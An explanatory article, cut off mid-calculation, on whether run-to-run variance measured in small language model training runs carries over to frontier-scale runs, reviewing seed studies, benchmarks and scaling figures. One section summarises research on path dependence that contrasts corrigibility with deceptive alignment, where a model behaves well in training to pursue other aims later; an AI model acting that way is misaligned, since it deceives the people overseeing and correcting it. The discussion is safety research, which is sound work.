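# Whether run-to-run differences found in small AI models carry over to the largest training runs

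## What repeating a training run tests, and why scale matters

Run-to-run variance is how much models differ when researchers train the same design on the same data more than once. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them as the network goes through a vast body of text in random order, until it predicts the text well. A number called the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the text. A rerun, which repeats the training with a new seed, produces different weights, and the resulting model may or may not behave like the first.

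Researchers can measure run-to-run differences in small models by repeating the training run many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest such collection, covers fifty runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of seven billion parameters each for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. Cost limits these studies, and van der Wal's team stopped at 410 million parameters because it preferred many seeds to bigger models. No developer has published a start-to-finish repeat of one of today's largest training runs. The evidence on run-to-run variance therefore comes from models much smaller than the ones people use, and it is an open question whether the differences shrink, persist or grow as runs get larger.

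One reason to repeat a training run is to measure how much its results vary by chance. If a developer changes the training data and the new model scores a point higher on a test, Madaan and colleagues hold that the gain counts only if it exceeds the seed variance, the spread in scores among runs of the old setup that differ only in their random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (a shorter, later stage of training for a particular task), compares a rerun to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. Its reruns changed only the seed, and the spread was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote, which ignores variation between runs. A developer with only one frontier run cannot measure this spread at that scale.

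### Gould's tape and Beatty's two senses of contingency

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked much the same question about the history of life, which nobody can repeat. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding it to some early point, erasing everything that came after, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result. His main example was the Burgess Shale, a bed of Cambrian fossils more than 500 million years old. Many of the animal forms in it died out, but a few survived, including *Pikaia*, an early chordate (the group that includes all vertebrates) and possibly an ancestor of humans. If survival was largely a matter of chance, *Pikaia* could easily die out in a replay, and humans might never evolve.

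John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, separated two claims in this argument in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006). In the unpredictability sense of contingency, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. In the causal-dependence sense, a different earlier state would have led to a different outcome. Beatty illustrates a process without causal dependence with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. It could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its resting place doesn't show where it started. Whales, by contrast, have no legs but still have the small remains of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors.

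The two senses call for different experiments. To test unpredictability, the researcher keeps the design and the data, changes the random seed, and checks whether the model comes out the same. To test causal dependence, the researcher keeps the seed and changes one event in training, for example by removing a batch of documents or raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for a thousand steps, and checks whether the change affected the finished model.

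Changing the seed is a slightly loose match for Gould's replay. A seed is a number that somebody enters, and a perfectly repeatable computer would produce the same model from the same seed every time, so strictly, a new seed alters the starting point. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty points out that Gould describes the replay inconsistently. In one place it begins "from an identical starting point", and in another somebody first alters an early event. Seeds can stand in for chance because developers choose them without knowing what any of them will do. All the runs still begin with the same deliberate choices by the developers.

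If many seeds lead to the same model, training resembles the bowl, at least for the starting points that the researchers tried. If they lead to different models, the design does not determine the outcome, but the disagreement alone does not show which moment of training was decisive. In a biological experiment that Beatty describes, Richard Lenski and his collaborators also restarted the process from intermediate points. They raised twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from identical clones in identical conditions. After 30,000 generations, none could feed on citrate, a chemical in their growth medium, but by 31,500 generations one could. The team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so it thawed ancestors of that population from before the change and let them evolve again several times. The ability kept coming back, which suggests that chance had already set this population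 apart before the ability appeared.

Developers of language models save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. A researcher can return to a checkpoint and continue training from it with new random choices or altered data. This continuation, called a branch, requires only the compute for the rest of the run, but it cannot reveal the effects of random choices made before the checkpoint.

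### What differs between two runs

Initialization, the random values that the weights have before training, is the first source of difference. Two networks of the same design start with different internal connections, and training builds on whichever happen to be useful.

The seed also determines data order. The model adjusts itself after each batch of text, so the effect of a document depends on what the model has already learned. The software that van der Wal and colleagues used shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed also changes which documents end up side by side and where they are cut. For this reason the team prefers the term "batch composition". When a new seed changes initialization and data order together, as in their main comparison, researchers need further experiments to attribute a difference between two runs to either one.

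The last source remains even when a developer reuses the seed. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Training spreads its sums over many processors, and their order can vary between runs unless the software fixes it, which usually slows training. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but each one affects the next adjustment of the weights, so two runs with the same seed can drift apart over many thousands of steps.

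### Levels at which two runs can agree

Whether two runs "came out the same" depends on what the researcher compares. The coarsest measure is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text. The next coarsest is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Two models with the same score can still disagree on many individual questions. If each gets 70% right and their mistakes never overlap, one is right and the other wrong on 60% of the questions. The disagreement was milder in the fifty small runs, where models of the same size trained with different seeds had mostly consistent accuracy but only moderate agreement on individual answers.

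Models can also give the same answers but differ internally, in how the network represents a fact or carries out a computation. The title of *Same features, different encodings*, a set of three case studies on simple tasks, describes one such possibility, in which networks learn the same features but store them differently. The case studies compared steady learning with learning in which the network mastered the task only after long overtraining, so they tell us more about the effect of the training path than about the effect of the seed. Finally, models can differ in how they behave on unfamiliar inputs, which neither the training data nor the benchmarks covered. Safety researchers care most about this level, and it is the hardest to examine because nobody can list the unfamiliar inputs in advance.

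Models with nearly the same loss can still differ in capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave an example in December 2026 when he published the loss curves of the company's Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. These models were not reruns of one another, and Kaplan's explanation was that reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful behaviour, can raise capability without changing the pretraining loss.

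Variance between runs may therefore shrink with scale at some levels but not others. Training pushes every run towards low loss, and the loss is averaged over an enormous amount of text, so many chance differences cancel. Training doesn't push runs together as directly on kinds of requests that the data never contained. Larger models might agree more closely than small ones on loss, but no more closely on how to handle a strange instruction.

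The choice of statistic matters as well. Van der Wal and colleagues define stability through the standard deviation of a result across seeds, which is roughly the typical distance of a run from the average. That works when results cluster around a middle value. But if half the runs learn a skill and score 90 while the other half score 10, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 40, even though no run scored near 50. A related problem is that a small change in how strongly a model favors each answer can turn a wrong answer into a right one, which a right-or-wrong score registers as a jump. Madaan and colleagues allow for this by measuring variance with both each benchmark's usual right-or-wrong score and a smoother measure of the same task.

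### How far the small runs are from the frontier

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction. About four more go into working out how to adjust each weight. (In designs that use only some of their parameters for any given token, only those count.)

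The largest of the fifty small runs trained a model with 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. Madaan and colleagues repeated runs that trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Each run of that size takes about 9 × 10²¹ operations, or twelve times as many.

The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is some 57,000 times the computation of one seven-billion-parameter run and about 680,000 times that of a 410-million-parameter run. Most developers keep such figures secret, so larger runs may exist. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The figure includes the training that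 follows pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" allows for the company's biggest models having used more. Even 10²⁶ operations would be about 11,000 times the computation of the seven-billion-parameter run.

Training computation grows about 350-fold from the smallest of the fifty runs, at 14 million parameters, to the seven-billion-parameter runs. It grows by a further factor of 10,000 to 60,000 from there to current frontier models. Reaching the frontier therefore means extending a trend line through the repeated runs by well over its own length, measured in factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training computation has also grown by a factor of five each year since 2020.

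Frontier models also differ from small ones in more than the amount of computation used to train them. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and frontier models go through extensive reinforcement learning, which the small pretraining suites leave out. Either difference could disrupt even a trend that held perfectly with size.

### Why it matters whether the run decides

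In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), the AI safety researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is low, the data and the training objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) largely determine what the model will be like, and any competent run produces much the same model. If it is high, two models could share a recipe and a score and still differ in how they apply what they learned to new situations.

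One of their diagrams gives an example in which training can end in either of two states, depending on which features the model learns early. One state is associated with corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction, and the other with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. If real training worked like this, a reassuring safety test would be evidence about the model tested, but much weaker evidence about a rerun of the same recipe or another laboratory's close copy.

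Hebbar and Hubinger expect that high path dependence would make early checks more trustworthy and early corrections more likely to stick, because traits visible halfway through training would tend to last. With low path dependence, a late reorganisation of the network could remove whatever an early check had found. They suspect, without proof, that the various kinds of path dependence go together, and they leave open whether more consistency between runs means less consistency over time. A commenter on the post thought that some training processes are probably path-dependent and others are not. The commenter added that one clear difference between two runs is enough to establish path dependence, whereas ruling it out would require showing that two models are equivalent on practically every input.

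Rerunning training with different seeds can also miss one kind of path dependence entirely, even if a thousand runs all agree. Hebbar and Hubinger list variance across seeds separately from sensitivity to small changes in the setup, and training can have little of the first but much of the second. Nearly every random start might lead to the same kind of model, while a brief, deliberate intervention, such as a hundred early steps under a slightly different objective, could steer training to an end state that chance would almost never reach.

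## Fifty runs from 14 million to 410 million parameters

PolyPythias builds on Pythia, a set of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 so that outsiders could study how language models change during training. Pythia had one run at each size. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine more at each of the five smallest sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), using the same code, settings and text but different seeds. Every run processed 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of English documents, in 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. The team published 154 checkpoints from every run, and several other groups have since reanalysed them.

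### Scores and single answers

The team tested the models on eight sets of questions. On four of them, every model did about as well as guessing. Larger models scored higher on the other four, which were ARC Easy and SciQ (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). Runs of the same size had similar scores on these four, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters. The seed therefore hardly matters to someone who only wants to know roughly how good a model of this kind will be, as long as nothing goes wrong in training.

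Agreement on individual questions was weaker. The team measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two models would get by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more matches than chance would give. Suppose each question has four options and both models use all four equally often. Chance agreement is then 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means the models gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Some of those matches occur because both models are right. Two models that each got 60% of the questions right, with unrelated mistakes, would have a kappa of about 0.22.

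In the PolyPythias runs, kappa peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. The team suspects that the early peak arose because the models had all picked up the same wrong default answers. Accuracy was still low at that stage, so the peak isn't a sign of shared knowledge. After step 10,000, with 93% of training left, each model's answers moved steadily closer to its own final ones but no closer to those of other runs.

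Results on tests of gender bias varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the tests, some of which are short or contain poor questions, rather than to real differences in bias. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check it directly.

### Learning in the same order

The runs also learned things in much the same order. The team trained small classifiers, called probes, to read seven kinds of information from the models' internal representations, such as a word's part of speech or the topic of a text. It measured the probes' accuracy, how compactly the model encoded the information, and how far the relevant directions in the model's internal space turned between checkpoints. Across model sizes, the average correlations in how these measures changed over training were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94, respectively.

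Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the stability of small models strongly indicates that of larger ones. The correlations support a narrower conclusion, because they compare the shape of learning curves at different sizes, and two sizes could have the same curve even if their seeds scattered around it very differently. High correlations are also unsurprising because the curves all start at chance, climb between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then level off. The turning of the directions roughly followed the learning rate, which rose and fell on a similar schedule at every size.

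*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a temporary mistake that also recurs from run to run. The paper tested Pythia models on sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", which should end with "Anna". Early in training, the models favour the repeated name, "Tom", and for a while do worse than chance. The same dip appeared in all nine of the additional 160-million-parameter runs the paper examined, where accuracy fell to 27.7% on average before it recovered.

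Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, estimated which documents moved a model's weights towards their final values at each stage. Literature contributed more early in training, and scientific and technical text contributed more later. This held for every ordinary seed they examined at 160 million and 410 million parameters except seed 3 at the larger size.

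The finer details of the models' internals differ more. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how models distribute attention, the mechanism by which they draw on earlier words, across 850 documents. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, pairs of Pythia runs that differed only in their seed had an average agreement of 0.82, while a model and its fine-tuned, instruction-following version averaged 0.97. A new seed seems to alter these patterns more than fine-tuning does, though the comparison is approximate because the seed pairs used longer stretches of text.

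### Two runs that went wrong

To find unusual runs, van der Wal and colleagues looked for final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for the same model size and test. Only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters qualified. Both had loss spikes, which also affect much larger runs, and both lost accuracy.

Both failures occurred at the largest size, 410 million parameters. If all fifty runs were equally likely to fail, two failures would both land in that group only about 4% of the time, so the result may suggest that training becomes less stable as models grow. But the pattern depends on what counts as a failure.

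Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the loss of the same models on web text from August 2026. They excluded runs whose loss exceeded the median for their size by more than 0.01 nats per byte of text (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). That left six of the ten runs at 14 million parameters, nine at 31 million, all ten at 70 million, nine at 160 million and eight at 410 million. Half of the eight excluded runs were at the smallest size.

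The earlier rule could hardly have caught those four, because it compares each run with the spread among runs of the same size, and several bad runs widen that spread. If four runs in ten were equally poor, each would lie only about 1.2 standard deviations below the average. The fifty runs therefore give no clear sign that failures become more or less common with size.

The default 160-million-parameter model, from the original Pythia release, was among those that failed the loss test. Van der Wal's team had used this model as the reference to calculate kappa at that size, so the agreement figures for that size may be a little too low.

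### Recognising the bad runs with smaller models

The weights of the two 410-million-parameter outliers began to change in an unusual way long before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked the weights by computing 14 statistics, such as variance, at every checkpoint and fitting a hidden Markov model to them. This kind of model represents a series of measurements as the output of a process that moves between a few hidden states. The fitted model assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, numbered 0 to 4. Each run could then be described as a sequence of states, which the team calls a training map.

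Nearly all the runs passed through the states in order and never went back. Seeds 3 and 4 entered state 2 too early, skipped state 3 to reach state 4, and later fell back to earlier states as their accuracy dropped.

The team then asked whether small models could help recognise a bad large run. It fitted a hidden Markov model to the runs of one small size, used it to assign each checkpoint of the 410-million-parameter runs to a state, and counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state. It then used a linear regression to relate these counts to the runs' final scores. The regression accounted for 96% or 97% of the variation in the scores when the states were learned from the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter models, but only 18% when they were learned from the 14-million-parameter models.

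The high figures make the method look more powerful than it is, because the small models supplied only the definitions of the states. The regression that linked those states to performance used the final scores of the 410-million-parameter runs, so a developer would have needed to know those scores already to make the prediction.

The regression also fitted five coefficients to only ten runs. The five counts always add up to 154, so only four are independent, and the intercept is the fifth coefficient. Four columns of random numbers would, on average, account for 4/9 of the variation, or 44%.

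One run also dominates the result. In the fitted scores, seed 4 is 2.8 standard deviations below the average and seed 3 is about 0.6 below, while the other eight runs are between 0.3 and 0.5 above it. (The paper labels these numbers coefficients, but they add to zero and reproduce the reported fit, as fitted scores would.) Seed 4 contributes about four-fifths of the variation, so any method that singles it out will appear to explain nearly all of it.

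The maps were much less useful for ordinary runs. The team fitted the same kind of regression within each of the four smaller sizes, which had no outliers by its definition. From the smallest of these sizes to the largest, the counts accounted for 75%, 64%, 41% and 3% of the variation. The last two figures are no better than random numbers would produce, and with ten runs per size, even the first two are weak evidence.

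The method would also be hard to use in practice. Reliable predictions required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, by which point a developer would have used 84% of the computation. The team also standardised the weight statistics across the ten seeds of each size before fitting the states, which a developer with a single run could not do. The finding that a serious failure leaves similar traces in the weights of models of different sizes is still useful, although the loss spikes would have revealed the failure anyway.

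The training maps also show that the timing of transitions between states varied more across runs at 410 million parameters than at 160 million. At 160 million, the runs changed state at nearly the same time, with standard deviations of at most 1,600 steps. At 410 million, the first three transitions varied by more than 20,000 steps, even without the two outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues do not explain the difference.

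### Four phases of agreement

A score or a multiple-choice answer reveals only part of what a language model predicts. At every point in a text, the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and two models can choose the same token with very different confidence. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

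KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) × log [p(w) / q(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and p and q are the probabilities from two models with different seeds. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly and grows the more they disagree. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives them 50% each, it is about 0.37 nats. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on.

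Training had four phases. Until about step 16, the models had learned almost nothing and spread their predictions nearly evenly over all tokens. Between steps 16 and 256, they rapidly became more alike because they were all learning how common each token is and ignoring the context. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use the context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again.

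In the third phase, the models' predictions grew further apart even though the loss kept falling. This can happen because there are many ways to improve on simple word frequencies. One run might first learn to complete common names while another learns which words follow a comma. Both would then predict the text better than before, but their predictions would differ more. They would have to agree only if their predictions were nearly perfect.

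The 410-million-parameter runs came back together fastest, while the smallest runs finished about as far apart as they had started. The study used only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so it included one of the two outliers at 410 million parameters. That outlier should make the largest models look less alike, so it can't explain why they came together faster.

Agreement between runs varied widely by kind of word, which the averages don't show. Predictions for frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", ended up fairly similar across seeds, while those for nouns, verbs and adjectives remained much further apart. On rare tokens, the models' predictions were further apart after training than before it. That comparison is slightly unfair, since untrained models agree only because they haven't learned anything, but it does mean that longer training had not made the runs agree on rare words.

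Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a related pattern. They used a separate seven-billion-parameter model to sort tokens by how uncertain the next word was, then compared the Pythia runs on the same tokens at every size. Disagreement fell quickly with size where the next token was easy to predict and slowly where it was hard, so hard tokens make up a larger share of the remaining disagreement as models grow.

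The slow return to agreement and the flat kappa near 0.5 can both be right, because kappa depends only on which answer a model ranks first. Probabilities can move closer together without changing that answer. The two teams also used different text, and closer agreement on common words would do little for science questions that depend on an unusual noun.

### How small a difference is enough

Van der Wal and colleagues included six extra runs at 160 million parameters in their public release to separate the effects of initialization and data order. They described three as having the original initialization but a new data order, and the other three as having the reverse.

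Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the three runs in the second group had the same initialization and data order as the original, despite the group's label. Their saved weights differed from the original model's at step 0 but matched them exactly at step 1, so something had reset them. The only trace of the new seed was in the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The optimizer keeps a running average of past adjustments, which still included a first entry calculated from the discarded weights.

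That was enough to leave the runs' final weights about as far from the original's as those of runs that had used a different data order. Tang and colleagues also retrained the original model with the same seeds and software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32, which changes the rounding. This rerun also diverged from the original. In their main test, which measured how easily one model passes a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data, the rerun and the original behaved about as differently as two models trained with different data orders.

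The mislabelling undermines Nishida and colleagues' earlier conclusion that changing the initialization had less effect than changing the data order, because their comparison relied on the three mislabelled runs, whose initialization had not changed. The best available evidence comes from a set of small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves. Runs that differed in both initialization and data order disagreed only about 4% more than runs that differed in initialization alone. Once two runs differ at all, the size of the initial difference seems to have little effect on how far apart they end up.

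### Size or length of training

Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size before its predictions become stable across seeds. In the Pythia runs, though, the smaller models also trained on more tokens per parameter. Every model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the smallest received about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the largest about 730. The Chinchilla scaling law, a well-known rule for the most efficient use of computation, would give the largest model 8.2 billion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. All the models trained on far more than that for their size, and the smallest exceeded it by the most.

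Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much runs of the same size disagree. They pooled the runs by averaging the logarithms of their predicted probabilities, then calculated how much lower the pool's loss was than the runs' average loss. This gap equals the average KL divergence between the pool and its members, so it is zero if the runs agree completely. The table gives their figures, excluding runs with unusually high loss, beside the number of training tokens per parameter. The last column compares the disagreement with the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a perfect model could avoid.

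| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Disagreement (nats per byte) | Share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 21,000 | 0.047 | 8.1% |
| 31 million | 9,700 | 0.044 | 8.9% |
| 70 million | 4,300 | 0.042 | 10.0% |
| 160 million | 1,900 | 0.034 | 10.6% |
| 410 million | 730 | 0.030 | 11.7% |

Disagreement falls slowly with size. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.138, so a tenfold larger model has about 27% less disagreement, and halving it takes about 150 times as many parameters. A check that included the high-loss runs gave an exponent of −0.169, which would mean halving takes about 60 times as many. A pair of 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models had a disagreement of 0.024, somewhat above the 0.021 the main trend predicts, although these two trained on a slightly different version of the data.

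The last column increases with model size because errors shrink faster than disagreements between runs do. Chance differences between runs therefore account for a greater share of what larger models still get wrong. The exact percentages depend on an estimate of how well a perfect model could do, which nobody knows precisely.

These results don't show whether runs of the small models differ more because the models are small or because they trained for so long relative to their size. There is some reason to suspect the length of training, since accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size below 410 million parameters. This late decline in small models is known as saturation. If runs decline in different ways, that alone could keep them from converging again.

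The published checkpoints can't settle the question, because comparing models at the same number of tokens per parameter introduces a new confound, the learning rate. A 14-million-parameter model reached 730 tokens per parameter after about 4,900 steps, when it had just entered the fourth phase and its learning rate was still close to the peak. The 410-million-parameter model reached the same ratio at the end of training, after its learning rate had come down.

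Excessive training of small models can't be the whole explanation for the decline in disagreement, because disagreement also declined with size in two collections whose larger models trained on more data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues analysed one of them, Delphi, which has models with 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters, three seeds at each size, and training data that increased from 1.2 billion to 160 billion tokens. The smallest model trained on about 3 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 17, so the ratio rises with size, whereas in Pythia it falls. Disagreement in Delphi declined with an exponent of −0.200. In the other collection, DataDecide, the exponents were −0.152 and −0.162 for two different sources of text. Some of the decline in both collections could come from the extra data.

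To vary model size and training data separately, the team trained its own small models, which read text one byte at a time and have up to 170 million parameters. Each training length ended with its own learning-rate reduction. Beyond 25 bytes of text per parameter, adding data barely changed the disagreement between runs, but adding parameters kept reducing it. This is the most direct evidence that size itself makes runs more alike, and it fits the theoretical expectation that wider networks vary less.

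But these experiments stopped at 400 bytes, or about 85 Pythia tokens, per parameter. The 410-million-parameter Pythia runs used almost nine times as much data per parameter, and the 14-million-parameter runs about 250 times as much. The finding that disagreement generally declines with model size looks sound. The claim that runs of the smallest models never come back into agreement is less well supported, because those runs trained far beyond the range in which anyone has tested the effect of extra data. Training a few 14-million-parameter models for a much shorter time, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, would test the claim with little compute.

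## Ten runs at seven billion parameters

The main published set of complete reruns above a few billion parameters comes from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. Madaan's team trained ten models with the seven-billion-parameter design of Llama 2, which Meta released openly in 2023. Each model trained on 210 billion tokens, about 30 per parameter, in 50,000 steps, which took roughly 60 hours on 256 processors. All ten runs used the same text in the same order, so they differed only in initialization. The team saved 21 checkpoints from each run and scored all of them on 13 benchmarks.

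The finished models scored almost the same on the longest tests. The table lists nine results, with the chance score, average score and standard deviation in percentage points. The last column converts the standard deviation into a number of questions.

| Test | Questions | Chance | Average score | Standard deviation | In questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 10,042 | 25 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 12 |
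| MMLU, cloze format (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25 | 37.5 | 0.12 | 17 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 50 | 76.9 | 0.39 | 7 |
| MMLU, standard format | 14,042 | 25 | 25.9 | 0.49 | 69 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 1,954 | 33 | 46.7 | 0.51 | 10 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 1,319 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 7 |
| ARC-C (harder school science) | 1,165 | 25 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 10 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 3 |
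| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 50 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 2 |

The standard deviations in the table differ largely because the tests have different numbers of questions. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each one is worth 0.6 points, and a standard deviation of 1.75 points amounts to about three problems. HellaSwag scores varied by about twelve questions, but the test has 10,042, so that is only about 0.1 points.

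Scores near chance look noisy for a different reason. The standard version of MMLU requires models to pick the letter of the right answer, and after 210 billion tokens they still scored near chance. Their scores varied by 69 questions, the most in the table. The standard deviation was 0.49 points at the end of training and averaged 0.57 over all checkpoints, whereas independent guesses would give about 0.37. A model that hasn't learned the format probably favours one letter, so its score depends on how often that letter is correct. The cloze version drops the letters and compares the probabilities of the answers themselves. On that version the same models scored 37.5% with a quarter of the spread, so they had learned some of the material.

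A low score also makes an ordinary spread look large by comparison. On GSM8k, the standard deviation is about an eighth of the average score. Madaan and colleagues divide the average by the standard deviation to get a signal-to-noise ratio, which is 608 for HellaSwag, 7.9 for GSM8k and 6.8 for HumanEval. This ratio is misleading for multiple-choice tests because lucky guesses count as signal. Standard MMLU has a ratio of 52, but it falls below 2 if only the part of the score above chance is counted as signal.

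The team also recommends replacing right-or-wrong scores with smoother measures based on the probabilities that a model gives to its answers. These measures have much higher signal-to-noise ratios, but the ratios have the same flaw, since guessing on MMLU produces a ratio of 348. How steadily a measure improves during training is better evidence. Switching to the smoother measure raised the rank correlation between training time and the result from 0.79 to 0.98 on HumanEval, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8k.

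Developers can use these figures to judge how large an improvement must be to be believable. Chance affects both runs in a comparison of two single runs, so the difference between them has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of one run. A new recipe would need a lead of about 2.4 points on ARC-C, or a third of a point on HellaSwag, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Larger swings at one to three billion parameters

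Results from a smaller model were less reassuring. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model eight times, using a different random seed and 100 billion tokens each time. Scores differed between runs by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 1 to 3 on similar tests. The differences reached 8 points on SWDE and 9 on FDA, which test how well a model retrieves facts from a document. Allen-Zhu concluded that many published comparisons between designs at this scale are statistically unreliable.

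The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Allen-Zhu reports the gap between the best and worst seed, while Madaan's team reports standard deviations. With eight runs, that gap is typically about 2.8 standard deviations, so a 4-point gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4. For the ten larger models, the typical gap would be 2.7 points on ARC-C and 5.4 on HumanEval. HellaSwag was among the steadiest tests in both studies. The biggest swings came from document tests that Madaan's team didn't use.

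The fixed data order in the seven-billion-parameter runs probably doesn't explain why they seem to vary less. After a reviewer asked about data order, Allen-Zhu repeated the experiment, changing only the initialization and keeping the data order fixed, and substantial variance remained. This fits the evidence from smaller models that almost any initial difference is enough to make two runs turn out differently.

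Differences in training may explain more. Allen-Zhu's model adjusted its weights after every 197,000 tokens, whereas the seven-billion-parameter models did so after every 4.1 million. Smaller batches like Allen-Zhu's make each adjustment noisier. Allen-Zhu's runs also used fewer tokens in total but more per parameter, 77 against 30. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

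Short runs can give stable scores. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model three times on only 21 billion tokens, changing both the initialization and the data order with each seed. The three runs averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 over ten tests, and the standard deviation on HellaSwag was 0.3 points. These figures vary somewhat less than final scores would, because the team averaged six checkpoints from the second half of each run.

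The same three models differed widely on parts of BLiMP, a grammar test that checks whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. Scores ranged from 72.4 to 79.3 on the subtest about quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"), and from 58.5 to 66.5 on the subtest about words such as "ever" that normally need a negative context. The models' ten-test averages were nearly identical, so how much the runs appear to differ depends on which scores a researcher looks at.

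A shorter test can make training runs appear to differ more. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had completed 90% of its training and finished it three times, each time on different text, instead of repeating the full training. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average over ten tests, and as high as 0.9 for single tests. On HellaSwag it was 0.5, about four times the figure for the ten seven-billion-parameter models. But Gao and colleagues used only 1,000 questions from each test. If the differences between runs on one question are unrelated to those on another, the full HellaSwag would have given roughly 0.15, close to the 0.12 at seven billion parameters. Three runs are too few to establish a precise match, but they suggest that much of the apparent gap came from the shorter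 test.

Loss varied the least. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3.1-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The final losses on held-out web text were 2.0235, 2.0240 and 2.0242 nats per token, a range of about 0.03%.

### How a stable score can hide unstable answers

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much disagreement a stable score can hide. Suppose that all runs agree on most of a test's N questions, but that a fraction f are coin flips. On each of these, every run has an even chance of being right, whatever happened on the other questions. One coin flip has a variance of 0.25, and the variances of independent flips add up, so the number of correct answers has a variance of f × N × 0.25. Taking the square root and dividing by N gives the standard deviation of the score:

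standard deviation = √(f × 0.25 / N)

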